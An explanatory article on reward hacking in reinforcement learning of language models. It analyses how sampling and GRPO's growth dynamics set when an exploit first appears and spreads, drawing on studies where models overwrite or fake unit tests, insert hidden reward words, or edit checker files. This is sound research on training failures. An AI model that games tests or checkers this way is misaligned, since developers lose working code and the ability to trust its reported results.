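# How exploration determines when exploits first appear in reinforcement learning

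## Why reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model samples

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models first train a network to predict very large amounts of text (pretraining), then usually show it worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then use reinforcement learning for skills such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

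The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want. For example, passing unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, is a proxy for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Where the proxy and the goal differ, a model can earn a high reward without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this an exploit, or a reward hack. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, sorts exploits into those that satisfy the letter of a badly specified reward and those that break a limit the designers thought the training environment enforced.

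An exploit can be available to a model from the start of training, go unused for a long time, and then suddenly spread through its output. Following a single round of training helps explain why.

### One training step

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small open-weight language models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each prompt contained the problem, a few lines of starter code and a notice that a function named run_tests() would evaluate the solution. By default, each training step used 16 problems, and the model wrote 16 separate answers to each, for a total of 256. Each complete answer is called a rollout.

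The 16 answers to a problem differ because a language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one according to those probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and in this role researchers call it the policy.

Next, a program scored every rollout, giving half a point to code that compiled and three more to code that passed the tests. Deng and colleagues had built a loophole into this scoring. The prompt mentioned run_tests() but didn't show it, so the model could write its own version, and the scorer gave the three points if the code passed either the real tests or the model's. Writing a test function that approved any code therefore earned as many points as writing a correct solution.

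The step ends by turning scores into changes to the network. For this Deng and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt and with nothing else. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the average reward. GRPO uses the group's mean as that estimate, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. The original DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 rollouts per question. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so an irrelevant preamble in a successful answer gets as much credit as the line that made the answer succeed.

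What happens with these advantages is easiest to see in the derivation that Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give. They set aside two further parts of the algorithm: a cap on how far one update can go, and the KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. What remains, for one prompt with G rollouts, is

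update = (1/G) × (A₁ψ₁ + A₂ψ₂ + … + A_Gψ_G)

where ψᵢ is the direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to make rollout i more likely. (Mishra and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the length of this sum and not its form.) A positive advantage moves the network towards producing that rollout again, and a negative one moves it away. The sum runs over the rollouts in the group. A response that the policy could have produced, and didn't, has no term in it.

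### A group of four

Suppose a group has only four rollouts, and that the scoring is the one Deng and colleagues used. Five groups that might come up are these:

| Contents of the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four failed attempts that compile | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Three failed attempts, one honest solution | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| Three failed attempts, one exploit | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
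| Four honest solutions | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Three honest solutions, one exploit | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from them. Each reward equals the group average, so the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. *ExTra* (2026) states the usual convention, which sets the advantages to zero in this case, and proves that the reward-driven part of the update is then zero too. Any KL penalty still applies, but it carries no information about which answers scored well.

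If the exploit were worth a thousand points instead of 3.5, the first row, with its four failures, would not change, because no rollout collected those points. The size of the reward hardly matters once a rollout finds the exploit, either. A lone exploit among three equal failures gets an advantage of 1.73 whether it earns 3.5 points or a thousand, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, so it depends only on how rare success is in the group. In a group of 16, a single success gets an advantage of about 3.9.

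The second and third rows are identical, which is what makes exploits a problem. In the last row, the policy sampled the exploit, but the exploit got no credit because every other sample in the group did equally well. Sampling is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement.

The policy gradient is an average over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-a-million exploit has a weight of one in a million. A training run only estimates this average, using a few hundred rollouts per step. The exploit therefore contributes nothing on almost every step, and far more than its proper share on the rare step when it is sampled. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the run, but that does not help predict what happens in a single run.

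The rule that reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model samples has two limits. First, an unsampled exploit gets no direct credit, but its probability can still change, because all responses share the same parameters and reinforcing one can make a related one more likely. Second, the rule applies only when the model learns from its own rollouts. Developers who add human demonstrations or another model's rollouts can introduce an exploit that the policy would not have found by itself.

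### Four events that run together

When people say a model "learned to cheat" at some point in training, they could mean any of four events, which may be far apart in time.

The loophole exists. This is a fact about the scoring program or the environment, and it is true before anyone trains anything.

A language model's policy almost always gives the exploit a non-zero probability. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain that the softmax function, which converts a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response that the generation rules allow has one too. Many of those responses are still "effectively invisible under finite sampling". The generation rules can also exclude some responses outright. Deng and colleagues, for instance, drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together made up 95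 per cent of the probability, so a response that needed a token outside that set could not occur. The exploit's initial rate is the share of rollouts that contain it before reinforcement learning begins.

First sampling is the first training step at which the policy samples a rollout containing the exploit. If each rollout independently has probability s of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one of n rollouts contains it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in ten thousand and a step has 256 rollouts, that chance is about 2.5 per cent.

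Onset is the step at which the exploit's frequency passes a stated threshold, and takeoff is the period in which the exploit goes from rare to common. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts contain a hack. A five per cent threshold would put onset earlier in the same run, so an onset figure means little without its threshold.

Wu and colleagues measured how much reinforcement learning depends on what a model can already sample, though they studied correct answers rather than exploits. They had models answer the same questions many times before and after training, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question in their six main comparisons. Of the questions the trained model solved, at most two per cent were ones the original model never solved. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate on a single attempt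 from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle. Training mostly made the models more reliable at producing answers they could already reach with enough attempts.

Training can sometimes go beyond this limit. One of the trained models solved 48 questions that the original had failed at every attempt. A training run samples many rollouts from a policy that keeps changing, so it may find behaviors that a few thousand samples from the starting model miss. Still, the result suggests that such finds are the exception.

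### Where the idea comes from

Exploits attracted attention in video games well before they did in language models. The best-known case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gave points for hitting targets along a race course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, without having to finish the race. This exploit was probably not hard to find, since the boat earned points for every target it hit by accident.

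A scoring bug in the Atari game Qbert was better hidden. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that finished the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game failed to move on to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of such stories, lists the bug as previously unknown. It had been in the game all along but went unnoticed until an agent ran into it.

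Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents on Qbert with the same settings, and the scores suggest that finding the bug depended on luck. At the end of training, one agent averaged about 263,000 points over 30 test games, while the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. At an earlier checkpoint, none had averaged more than 8,000. It looks as though one run in three found the bug, and only with the longer training time. Even the successful agent scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, all played with the same network. The training method was an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the network's parameters, plays a game with each of several hundred variants and moves the parameters towards those of the best variants. Unlike GRPO, it explores by varying the network instead of its individual actions. But it depends on luck in the same way, because only the variants that have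 played a game can influence the next network.

Turner (2022) makes the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner proposed that reward only changes the agent, by making the kinds of action that led to it more likely in similar situations. At the time, reinforcement learning agents were commonly described as seeking reward. Theorems do guarantee, under certain conditions, that an agent ends up with the best possible policy. Value iteration, one method with such a guarantee, keeps a table of how good every state of the world is and passes the value of distant states back to nearer ones. If drugs on the other side of the world would be hugely rewarding, enough passes will send the agent across the world to take them.

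Turner argues that practical agents will not try every action at least once, because an agent that did would soon destroy itself. Turner makes the same point about people: "Your learning algorithm doesn't force you to try drugs." A reward that the agent never collects does not change the agent.

Turner considers the objection that an agent might press its own reward button early on, while exploring. Turner answers that the agent would then become more likely to press it again, so the designers should keep the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. This is a large concession, because it makes the outcome depend on what the agent happens to try and when.

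The essay's main thesis, that trained agents will not generally come to value reward for its own sake, is more disputed. The timing of exploits does not depend on it, since a model can fake a test without caring about reward. Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of their environment, a family that includes GRPO. Turner also reported not yet having analysed what changes when the agent starts out as a pretrained language model. This gap matters because, as Rogero writes, some current models reason explicitly about how to fool the program that grades them, whereas simple early algorithms found high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident". A model that can work out an exploit during a rollout may sample it far sooner than one that has to find it by chance. In both cases, the update rule credits the exploit only after it has appeared in a rollout.

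The claim to test is that exploration, the range of things the policy tries during training, determines when an exploit becomes available to reinforce. If that is right, the policy should first sample an exploit earlier when each rollout is more likely to contain it or when there are more rollouts. Extending the claim to onset would need further argument, because Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial rate sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its rollouts were hacks. How fast an exploit spreads must therefore also depend on something other than when it is first discovered.

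## The wait and the takeoff: the arithmetic of a rare exploit

The delay between the start of training and the onset of an exploit has two parts. The policy first has to sample the exploit, which then has to grow from perhaps one rollout in a thousand to a large share of every batch. Counting rollouts is enough to estimate the first part. The second depends heavily on how the training algorithm turns a rare success into a change in probability.

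### Waiting for the first sample

Call a rollout that contains the exploit a hit. By the formula for first sampling given earlier, a training step with N independent rollouts, each a hit with probability p, contains at least one hit with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

While Np is well below one, this is very nearly Np. The average wait for the first hit is one divided by the chance per step, so about 1/(Np) steps. With 256 rollouts per step, which is the default of Deng and colleagues, the formula gives:

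| Rate p | Chance of a hit in one step | Average wait in steps | Chance of any hit in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 1.1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 4.4 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 40 | 99.4% |
| 0.001% | 0.26% | 391 | 40% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.026% | 3,907 | 5% |

A 200-step run of this size draws 51,200 samples. An exploit that occurs much more often than once in 51,200 samples will almost certainly turn up, and a much rarer one probably won't. If it occurs once in a million samples, 19 out of 20 runs will finish without sampling it, and inspecting them would reveal no sign of the loophole.

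The wait varies widely around its average. When the average is 40 steps, about one run in twenty gets its first hit within two steps, and another one in twenty waits more than 118. Runs with identical settings can therefore have quite different histories through luck alone.

The formula also assumes that hits are spread evenly over the training problems, which they may not be. Suppose the model uses the exploit in 10 per cent of its attempts at 1 per cent of the problems, and never on the rest, so that the overall rate is 0.1 per cent. A step of 16 problems with 16 rollouts each will usually include none of the problems where the exploit occurs. The average wait therefore rises from 4.4 steps to about 8, although the expected number of hits per step is the same. The rate can also drift before the first hit, because every update to the network changes many behaviours at once.

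### What a single hit is worth

One hit does not make an exploit common. Suppose that each hit multiplies the exploit's rate by 1 + g, where g is some small number such as 0.05. The policy waits about 1/(Np₀) steps for the first hit, where p₀ is the initial rate. The wait for the second hit is shorter by a factor of 1 + g, the wait for the third is shorter again, and so on. Ignoring the ceiling at 100 per cent, the waits add up to

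(1/(Np₀)) × (1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + …) = (1/(Np₀)) × (1+g)/g

If the exploit's rate doubled each time it was sampled, the total delay would be twice the wait before it was first sampled. If the rate rose by only 5 per cent each time, the delay would be 21 times that wait, and nearly all of it would come after that first sample. In both cases the delay is proportional to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the initial rate, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

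The first doubling takes half of this total. If an exploit takes 100 steps to become common, its frequency takes about 50 of them to rise from 0.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a change too small to notice on an ordinary chart.

The assumption that every hit has the same effect is doing a lot of work here. Whether it holds depends on the update rule.

### Three growth laws

The simplest case is a policy that chooses between two behaviours on a single prompt. It picks the exploit with probability p and otherwise makes an honest attempt, and the exploit earns Δ more reward. The network gives each behaviour a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

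Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive how the logits move when training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps. The logit ηᵢ of behaviour i changes at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

where wᵢ is the behaviour's probability, rᵢ is its average reward and R̄ is the average reward of the policy as a whole. The exploit earns (1 − p)Δ more than the policy's average, so its logit rises at the rate p(1 − p)Δ. The honest attempt's logit falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 2p(1 − p)Δ. A small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

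dp/dt = c·p²(1 − p)²

with c equal to 2Δ times the learning rate.

Under this law, rarity slows an exploit's growth in two ways. The policy seldom samples the exploit, so the average push on its logit is small, and a given push changes the probability less when the behaviour is unlikely. When p₀ is small, the probability takes about 1/(c·p₀) to rise from p₀ to one half, which agrees with the sum of waits above.

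Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, single out this slowness as a defect of softmax policy gradients and compare it with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. In that equation a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For two behaviours this comes to

dp/dt = c·p(1 − p)

which is ordinary logistic growth, exponential at first. One factor of p(1 − p) has gone, and the delay shrinks from order 1/p₀ to order ln(1/p₀). As Barzdukas and colleagues note, a policy also follows the replicator equation if it uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the parameters do.

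Hennes and colleagues use a coin-matching game to show the effect of the missing factor. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest, so a good learner has to switch to tails. By then the softmax learner has made tails very unlikely, and that low probability slows its switch. An algorithm called Hedge, which in continuous time follows the replicator equation, switches quickly. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the softmax learner's total shortfall grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed constant. Both learners saw the payoff of every option in every round, so the softmax learner's shortfall was not caused by a failure to discover tails.

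In theory, GRPO lies between these two cases. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several algorithms for training language models on pass/fail rewards perform gradient ascent on an increasing function h of the success probability p. For plain policy gradient, h is p. GRPO divides the update by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes h roughly the arcsine of √p. Dividing by the variance instead makes h close to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

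In the two-behaviour case, the growth rate is the plain one multiplied by h′(p), the slope of that function. With a pass for the exploit and a fail for the honest attempt, this gives three laws:

| Update | Growth rate of p | Delay from p₀ to one half, for small p₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | c·p²(1 − p)² | 1/(c·p₀) |
| Divided by the standard deviation, large groups | c·[p(1 − p)]^(3/2) | 2/(c·√p₀) |
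| Divided by the variance (also the replicator equation) | c·p(1 − p) | ln(1/p₀)/c |

Davis and Recht also discuss rejection sampling, which discards the failures and trains on the successes as if they were worked examples. This method approximately performs gradient ascent on ln p, so its early growth follows the third law.

Numerical values make the delays easier to compare. Setting c to 1 fixes the unit of time, but because c will differ between algorithms, only comparisons within a row are very informative.

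| Update | Delay from 1% | Delay from 0.1% | Delay from 0.01% | Share of the delay from 0.1% spent below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 108 | 1,013 | 10,017 | 89% |
| Standard deviation, large groups | 20 | 63 | 200 | 69% |
| Variance | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 33% |

Making an exploit ten times rarer multiplies the delay by about ten under the first law and by about three under the second. Under the third, it adds 2.3 units to the delay, however rare the exploit already was.

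All three laws produce a curve that looks flat and then steep, because the growth rate increases with p until p reaches one half. Nothing needs to change in the policy or the environment at the moment of takeoff. Even under the third law, where the odds of the exploit multiply by the same factor at every step, a third of the delay passes before the exploit reaches 1 per cent. That stretch looks flat on a chart that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, but a logarithmic axis would show it as a steady climb.

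### Why groups of sixteen behave differently

The law with exponent 3/2 holds for GRPO only if the groups are large. GRPO calculates the standard deviation from the rollouts it has just sampled for a prompt, and a group of 16 provides very little information about a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

With unlimited samples, the advantage of a hit would be about 1/√p, or 32 for an exploit at 0.1 per cent. This advantage grows as the exploit gets rarer, which lowers the exponent from 2 to 3/2. In a group of 16, the advantage can't exceed √15, or about 3.9, which a lone hit gets whether the exploit's true rate is one in a hundred or one in a million.

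In Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, the multiplier h′(p) levels off at √(G − 1) near p = 0, where G is the group size, instead of rising without limit. GRPO with groups of 16 therefore follows the plain law with a constant about 3.9 times as large, until the exploit reaches a rate of several per cent and groups with two or more hits become common. The exploit's rate takes 905 units to grow from 0.1 to 1 per cent under the plain law, about 236 with groups of 16, and 43 under the large-group law.

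So the assumption that every hit is worth the same roughly holds for a rare exploit under GRPO, and the delay should again grow like 1/p₀ rather than 1/√p₀. When p₀ is 0.1 per cent, a group would need about a thousand rollouts to get the full benefit of the square root.

### What the two-behaviour model leaves out

A policy with two options and one prompt is much simpler than a language model, but Barzdukas and colleagues checked that a real model can act roughly like a mixture of fixed behaviours. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two named roles, each about half the time. Only one role answered correctly on the questions used for reinforcement learning, and training raised that role's probability to nearly 100 per cent. But a behaviour that starts at one half has already passed the slow part of the curve, so the experiment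 doesn't test the long delay.

In a third behaviour, which can make the delay much longer, the policy first moves towards a second-best action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, in which the algorithm follows the exact gradient, so the delay doesn't depend on lucky samples. When the best action started with a probability of 5 per cent and the second best with 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

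Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two behaviours earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more likely pulls further ahead. In the LeetCode environment of Deng and colleagues, an answer that fakes the tests earns exactly as much as an honest solution. The two-behaviour arithmetic therefore overestimates the exploit's growth on problems that the model often solves honestly. It fits best on problems that the model nearly always fails.

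The laws also omit the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with pass/fail rewards still raises the success probability to a fixed value above the original model's. The analysis assumes the policy reaches the optimum of each round's objective in one step, so it gives the final success probability but not the number of training steps needed to reach it.

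Finally, the laws describe how the rate changes on average. While an exploit is so rare that most steps have no hits, its actual rate stays flat or drifts for unrelated reasons, then jumps when a hit occurs. The equations instead predict a gradual rise.

### A measured case: overwriting the tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, provide a case where both the initial rate and the onset of an exploit are known. They wanted an exploit that was almost absent before training and that a small model would learn from training alone, without prompts or examples encouraging it. They chose the run_tests() loophole in LeetCode problems that Deng and colleagues also studied.

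The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, with its reasoning mode turned off. They took medium and hard problems and removed those that the model already solved in all 16 attempts. This left 992 problems for training and 113 for testing. Before training, the model solved about 20 per cent of the training problems per attempt. Training used GRPO for 200 steps, each with 16 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. A rollout counted as a reward hack if its code failed the real tests but passed the tests that the model had written. The researchers classed a run as having "reward hacked" once these rollouts outnumbered the correct ones in a training step.

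Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run without countermeasures, hacks became more common than correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, the model hacked in 79 per cent of its answers to the test problems, and in another 14 per cent it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function.

The exploit took many forms. Some answers defined a test function that returned without checking anything. Others printed the results instead of checking them, tested only the easy examples from the problem statement, or included wrong test cases that matched the model's own wrong output. The expected wait for the first hit depends only on the combined rate of all these variants.

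The same researchers later repeated the experiment with more runs in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B ten times for 400 steps, changing the order of the training data each time. On the standard set of problems, the model ended up hacking in all ten runs without a monitor. Although the exploit was rare at the start, its emergence at this scale of training was evidently not a fluke.

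At a rate of 0.09 per cent and 256 rollouts per step, each step has about a 21 per cent chance of containing a hit, so the first hit should come after four or five steps. The chance of at least one hit by step 20 is about 99 per cent. Even if the rate had never risen, the policy would have sampled the exploit about 18 times by step 80. Most of the delay was therefore the time the exploit's rate took to grow, rather than the wait for discovery. Using the sum of waits, a delay of 80 to 100 steps means that each hit raised the exploit's rate by around 5 per cent.

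This conclusion depends on an uncertain figure. The usual evaluation in *Steering RL Training* sampled each of the 113 test problems ten times. If the figure comes from that evaluation, it represents a single hit, since one in 1,130 is 0.09 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about 0.002 to 0.5 per cent, which would put the expected first hit anywhere between step 1 and step 174. The figure also includes failed attempts, which earn no reward for passing, so the rate of hits that GRPO could reinforce was presumably lower.

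The timing of the runs also supports the growth explanation. Waiting times for a rare event vary widely. If waiting alone had caused a delay averaging 90 steps, the chance of three runs all falling between steps 80 and 100 would be less than one in a thousand. The study used three runs per setup, and they did fall in about that range. Growth that depends on many hits has much more regular timing, because the luck of each hit averages out.

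The onset step alone isn't enough to identify the growth law the runs followed, because any of the laws can produce any onset with a suitable constant. The length of the ramp is more informative. Wong and colleagues put the share of correct answers at about 35 per cent when hacking breaks out, so the crossover probably comes when hacks make up roughly a third of all rollouts. Suppose that the exploit took 80 steps to grow from 0.09 to 35 per cent. The climb from 1 to 35 per cent would take only the last 8 steps or so under the plain law, about 23 under the large-group GRPO law, and about 50 under logistic growth. Plotting each run's hack rate on a logarithmic axis would therefore help distinguish the laws. However, Wong and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, and none of the three laws accounts for that.

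### Planted keywords

To see how the delay depends on the initial rate, one needs several exploits of different rarity in otherwise similar runs. The AI company Prime Intellect tried this by planting the exploits itself. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small model called Llama 3.2 1B Instruct wrote short texts for a reward with two components:

reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

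The visible part of the reward scored the task described in the prompt. The hidden part rewarded text that contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned, and w set the hidden part's weight. Checking for a word requires no judgement, so it was clear when the model was exploiting the hidden reward. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch of 128 rollouts.

To test the effect of rarity, the researchers prompted the model for a story about an ancient forest. They picked six words that ranged from natural to out of place in such a story, and trained the model separately on each. The table below gives their results, with an added column for the number of hits expected in 640 samples at each baseline rate.

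| Hidden word | Baseline rate | Hits in 640 samples | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, as all three growth laws imply. Prime Intellect reports that each doubling of the baseline rate saves three to five steps when the rate is above about 1 per cent. The company says the relationship "flattens" below 1 per cent because an early search phase takes up most of the time.

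The first half of this description is about right, since each doubling of the rate between "midnight" and "forgotten" saves three steps. The second half is hard to reconcile with the table, where a doubling saves about 15 steps between "ocean" and "midnight" and more than 55 between "Tuesday" and "copper". The relationship looks flat only between "copper" and "ocean", which are one step apart. Taken at face value, the table shows it getting steeper at low rates.

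The proposed reason would also make the relationship steeper. If most of the delay were spent waiting for the first sample, the delay would grow in proportion to 1/p₀, which curves sharply upwards on this scale. But with 128 rollouts per step, a word at 0.16 per cent should appear after about five steps, and one at 0.47 per cent after about two. Most of the 44 steps for "ocean" and the 100 for "Tuesday" were therefore not spent waiting for the first sample.

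The steepening may not be reliable, because the baseline rates for the rarest words are uncertain. All six baseline rates correspond to whole numbers of hits in 640 samples (five batches of 128), which suggests that this was the sample size. If so, each step between the three rarest words is a single hit. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.004 to 0.9 per cent for "Tuesday" and 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for "ocean", so their true rates could easily be in the opposite order.

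The growth laws don't explain the delays any better than the company's reading does. With each law's constant set to match "midnight", the following table shows the delays the law predicts for the other words from their reported rates. The table omits "whisper" because it started above 50 per cent.

| Hidden word | Observed | Plain | Standard deviation, large groups | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
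| Forgotten | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| Copper | 45 | 83 | 41 | 25 |
| Tuesday | over 100 | 165 | 58 | 28 |

The variance law fits the more common words but fails badly on the rare ones. The plain law predicts delays that are too long for the rare words and too short for "forgotten". The middle law comes closest for "copper" but predicts barely half the delay for "Tuesday". The errors in the baseline rates are so large that six words aren't enough to tell which law is right, and only four of the six have usable delays, since "whisper" has none and "Tuesday" has only a lower limit.

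One constant also may not fit every word. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it left the rest of the vocabulary almost unchanged. "Tuesday" is out of place in such a story, and rewarding it shifted nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up by 20, and moved the model towards a different kind of story. The delay for "Tuesday" may reflect how much else had to change as well as how rare the word was. A better test would vary the initial rate of a single exploit, measure that rate with tens of thousands of samples, and repeat each run several times.

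### The three phases

Prime Intellect followed the takeoff more closely in runs where the hidden word was "silver". The prompts asked for a short text that met formal requirements, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. The company distinguishes three phases. In the baseline phase, the share of texts containing "silver" stays near zero, as does the variance of the hidden reward within each group of rollouts. In the fast ramp, which lasts roughly 20 steps, the share rises to about half and the variance climbs steeply. At liftoff, the share passes 50 per cent for good, and the variance falls back towards zero as nearly every text comes to include the word.

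The variance peaked within two steps of liftoff in every run in which the model hacked, when the word's frequency was between 34 and 58 per cent. The company acknowledges that this is mostly arithmetic. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half, and the company defines liftoff as the point where the frequency crosses one half. The peak would therefore appear near liftoff whatever had caused the growth. All three growth laws are also steepest at one half, so the variance is highest when the exploit is spreading fastest. Earlier, when there is still time to step in, the variance is low. At a frequency of 1 per cent, it is 4 per cent of its maximum.

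The experiment also varied the difficulty of the visible task and the wording of the prompt. Both changed when the takeoff occurred, even though the hidden reward stayed the same. Deng and colleagues likewise found that the initial rate does not determine when the onset occurs. The constant c in the growth laws evidently reflects much that is unrelated to rarity.

### Is any exploit too rare to matter?

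Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow but not impossible, and that there is "no safe rarity threshold". The experiment supports this down to a measured baseline of 0.16 per cent, though the word with that baseline was still in just under half of all texts when training stopped. A baseline of 0.16 per cent is not very rare for an exploit. The LeetCode exploit was probably rarer, and it took over in every unmonitored run on the standard set of problems.

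The design could not have tested much lower rates. A run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step draws 12,800 samples, so an exploit with a rate of one in a million has about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing. Even if it did appear, its next appearance would be thousands of steps away unless the first had raised its rate enormously. A run of fixed length therefore has a practical threshold for an exploit's rate, roughly one divided by the total number of rollouts. The threshold falls as developers train for longer or sample more, so an exploit that is unlikely to appear in a small trial run can become likely to appear in a large one.

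## What the starting model already tends to do

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning set an exploit's initial rate, which is an input to the growth laws above. If the pretraining corpus includes programmers who fake their tests, or who complain about colleagues who do, the model may also have some probability of faking tests. These inherited probabilities are the base-model prior.

### Knowing an exploit and being inclined to use it

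Here, a model is capable of an exploit if it can carry it out when instructed to, and inclined to use it if it does so on training prompts without being instructed. The initial rate measures this inclination.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a case where the two diverged. The non-profit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checking program, and a secure checker showed which solutions really worked. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment, while others were hard for the best open coding models of the time. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that a model could in principle use to work out the exploit.

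The group first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the model feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run that the group charts, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Much of that gap came from genuine but buggy attempts at a solution that a flawed checker accepted.

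EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35 per cent of them. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS was at least five times as likely to use one without being asked.

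EleutherAI speculates that this explains why Qwen was so slow to hack under reinforcement learning. The comparison is incomplete, because the reinforcement learning runs used smaller Qwen models and the group had not yet reported the same runs for GPT-OSS. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiments, however, Qwen3-4B reliably learned to overwrite the tests. The prompts there leave out the test function, and a model that helpfully supplies it has already done part of what the exploit requires. A model's initial rate on one set of prompts therefore can't be assumed to hold in another environment.

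### Demonstrations in the fine-tuning data

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that an inclination to hack came from a small number of training examples. Their task is based on the number game Countdown, in which a player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. In this version the player must use each number exactly once.

The model receives the puzzle as two short Python files. One, solution.py, lists the numbers and the target and leaves a blank for the expression. The other, test.py, contains the function that checks the expression. The model has to return both files and can edit either one, so it can rewrite the checker or change the target.

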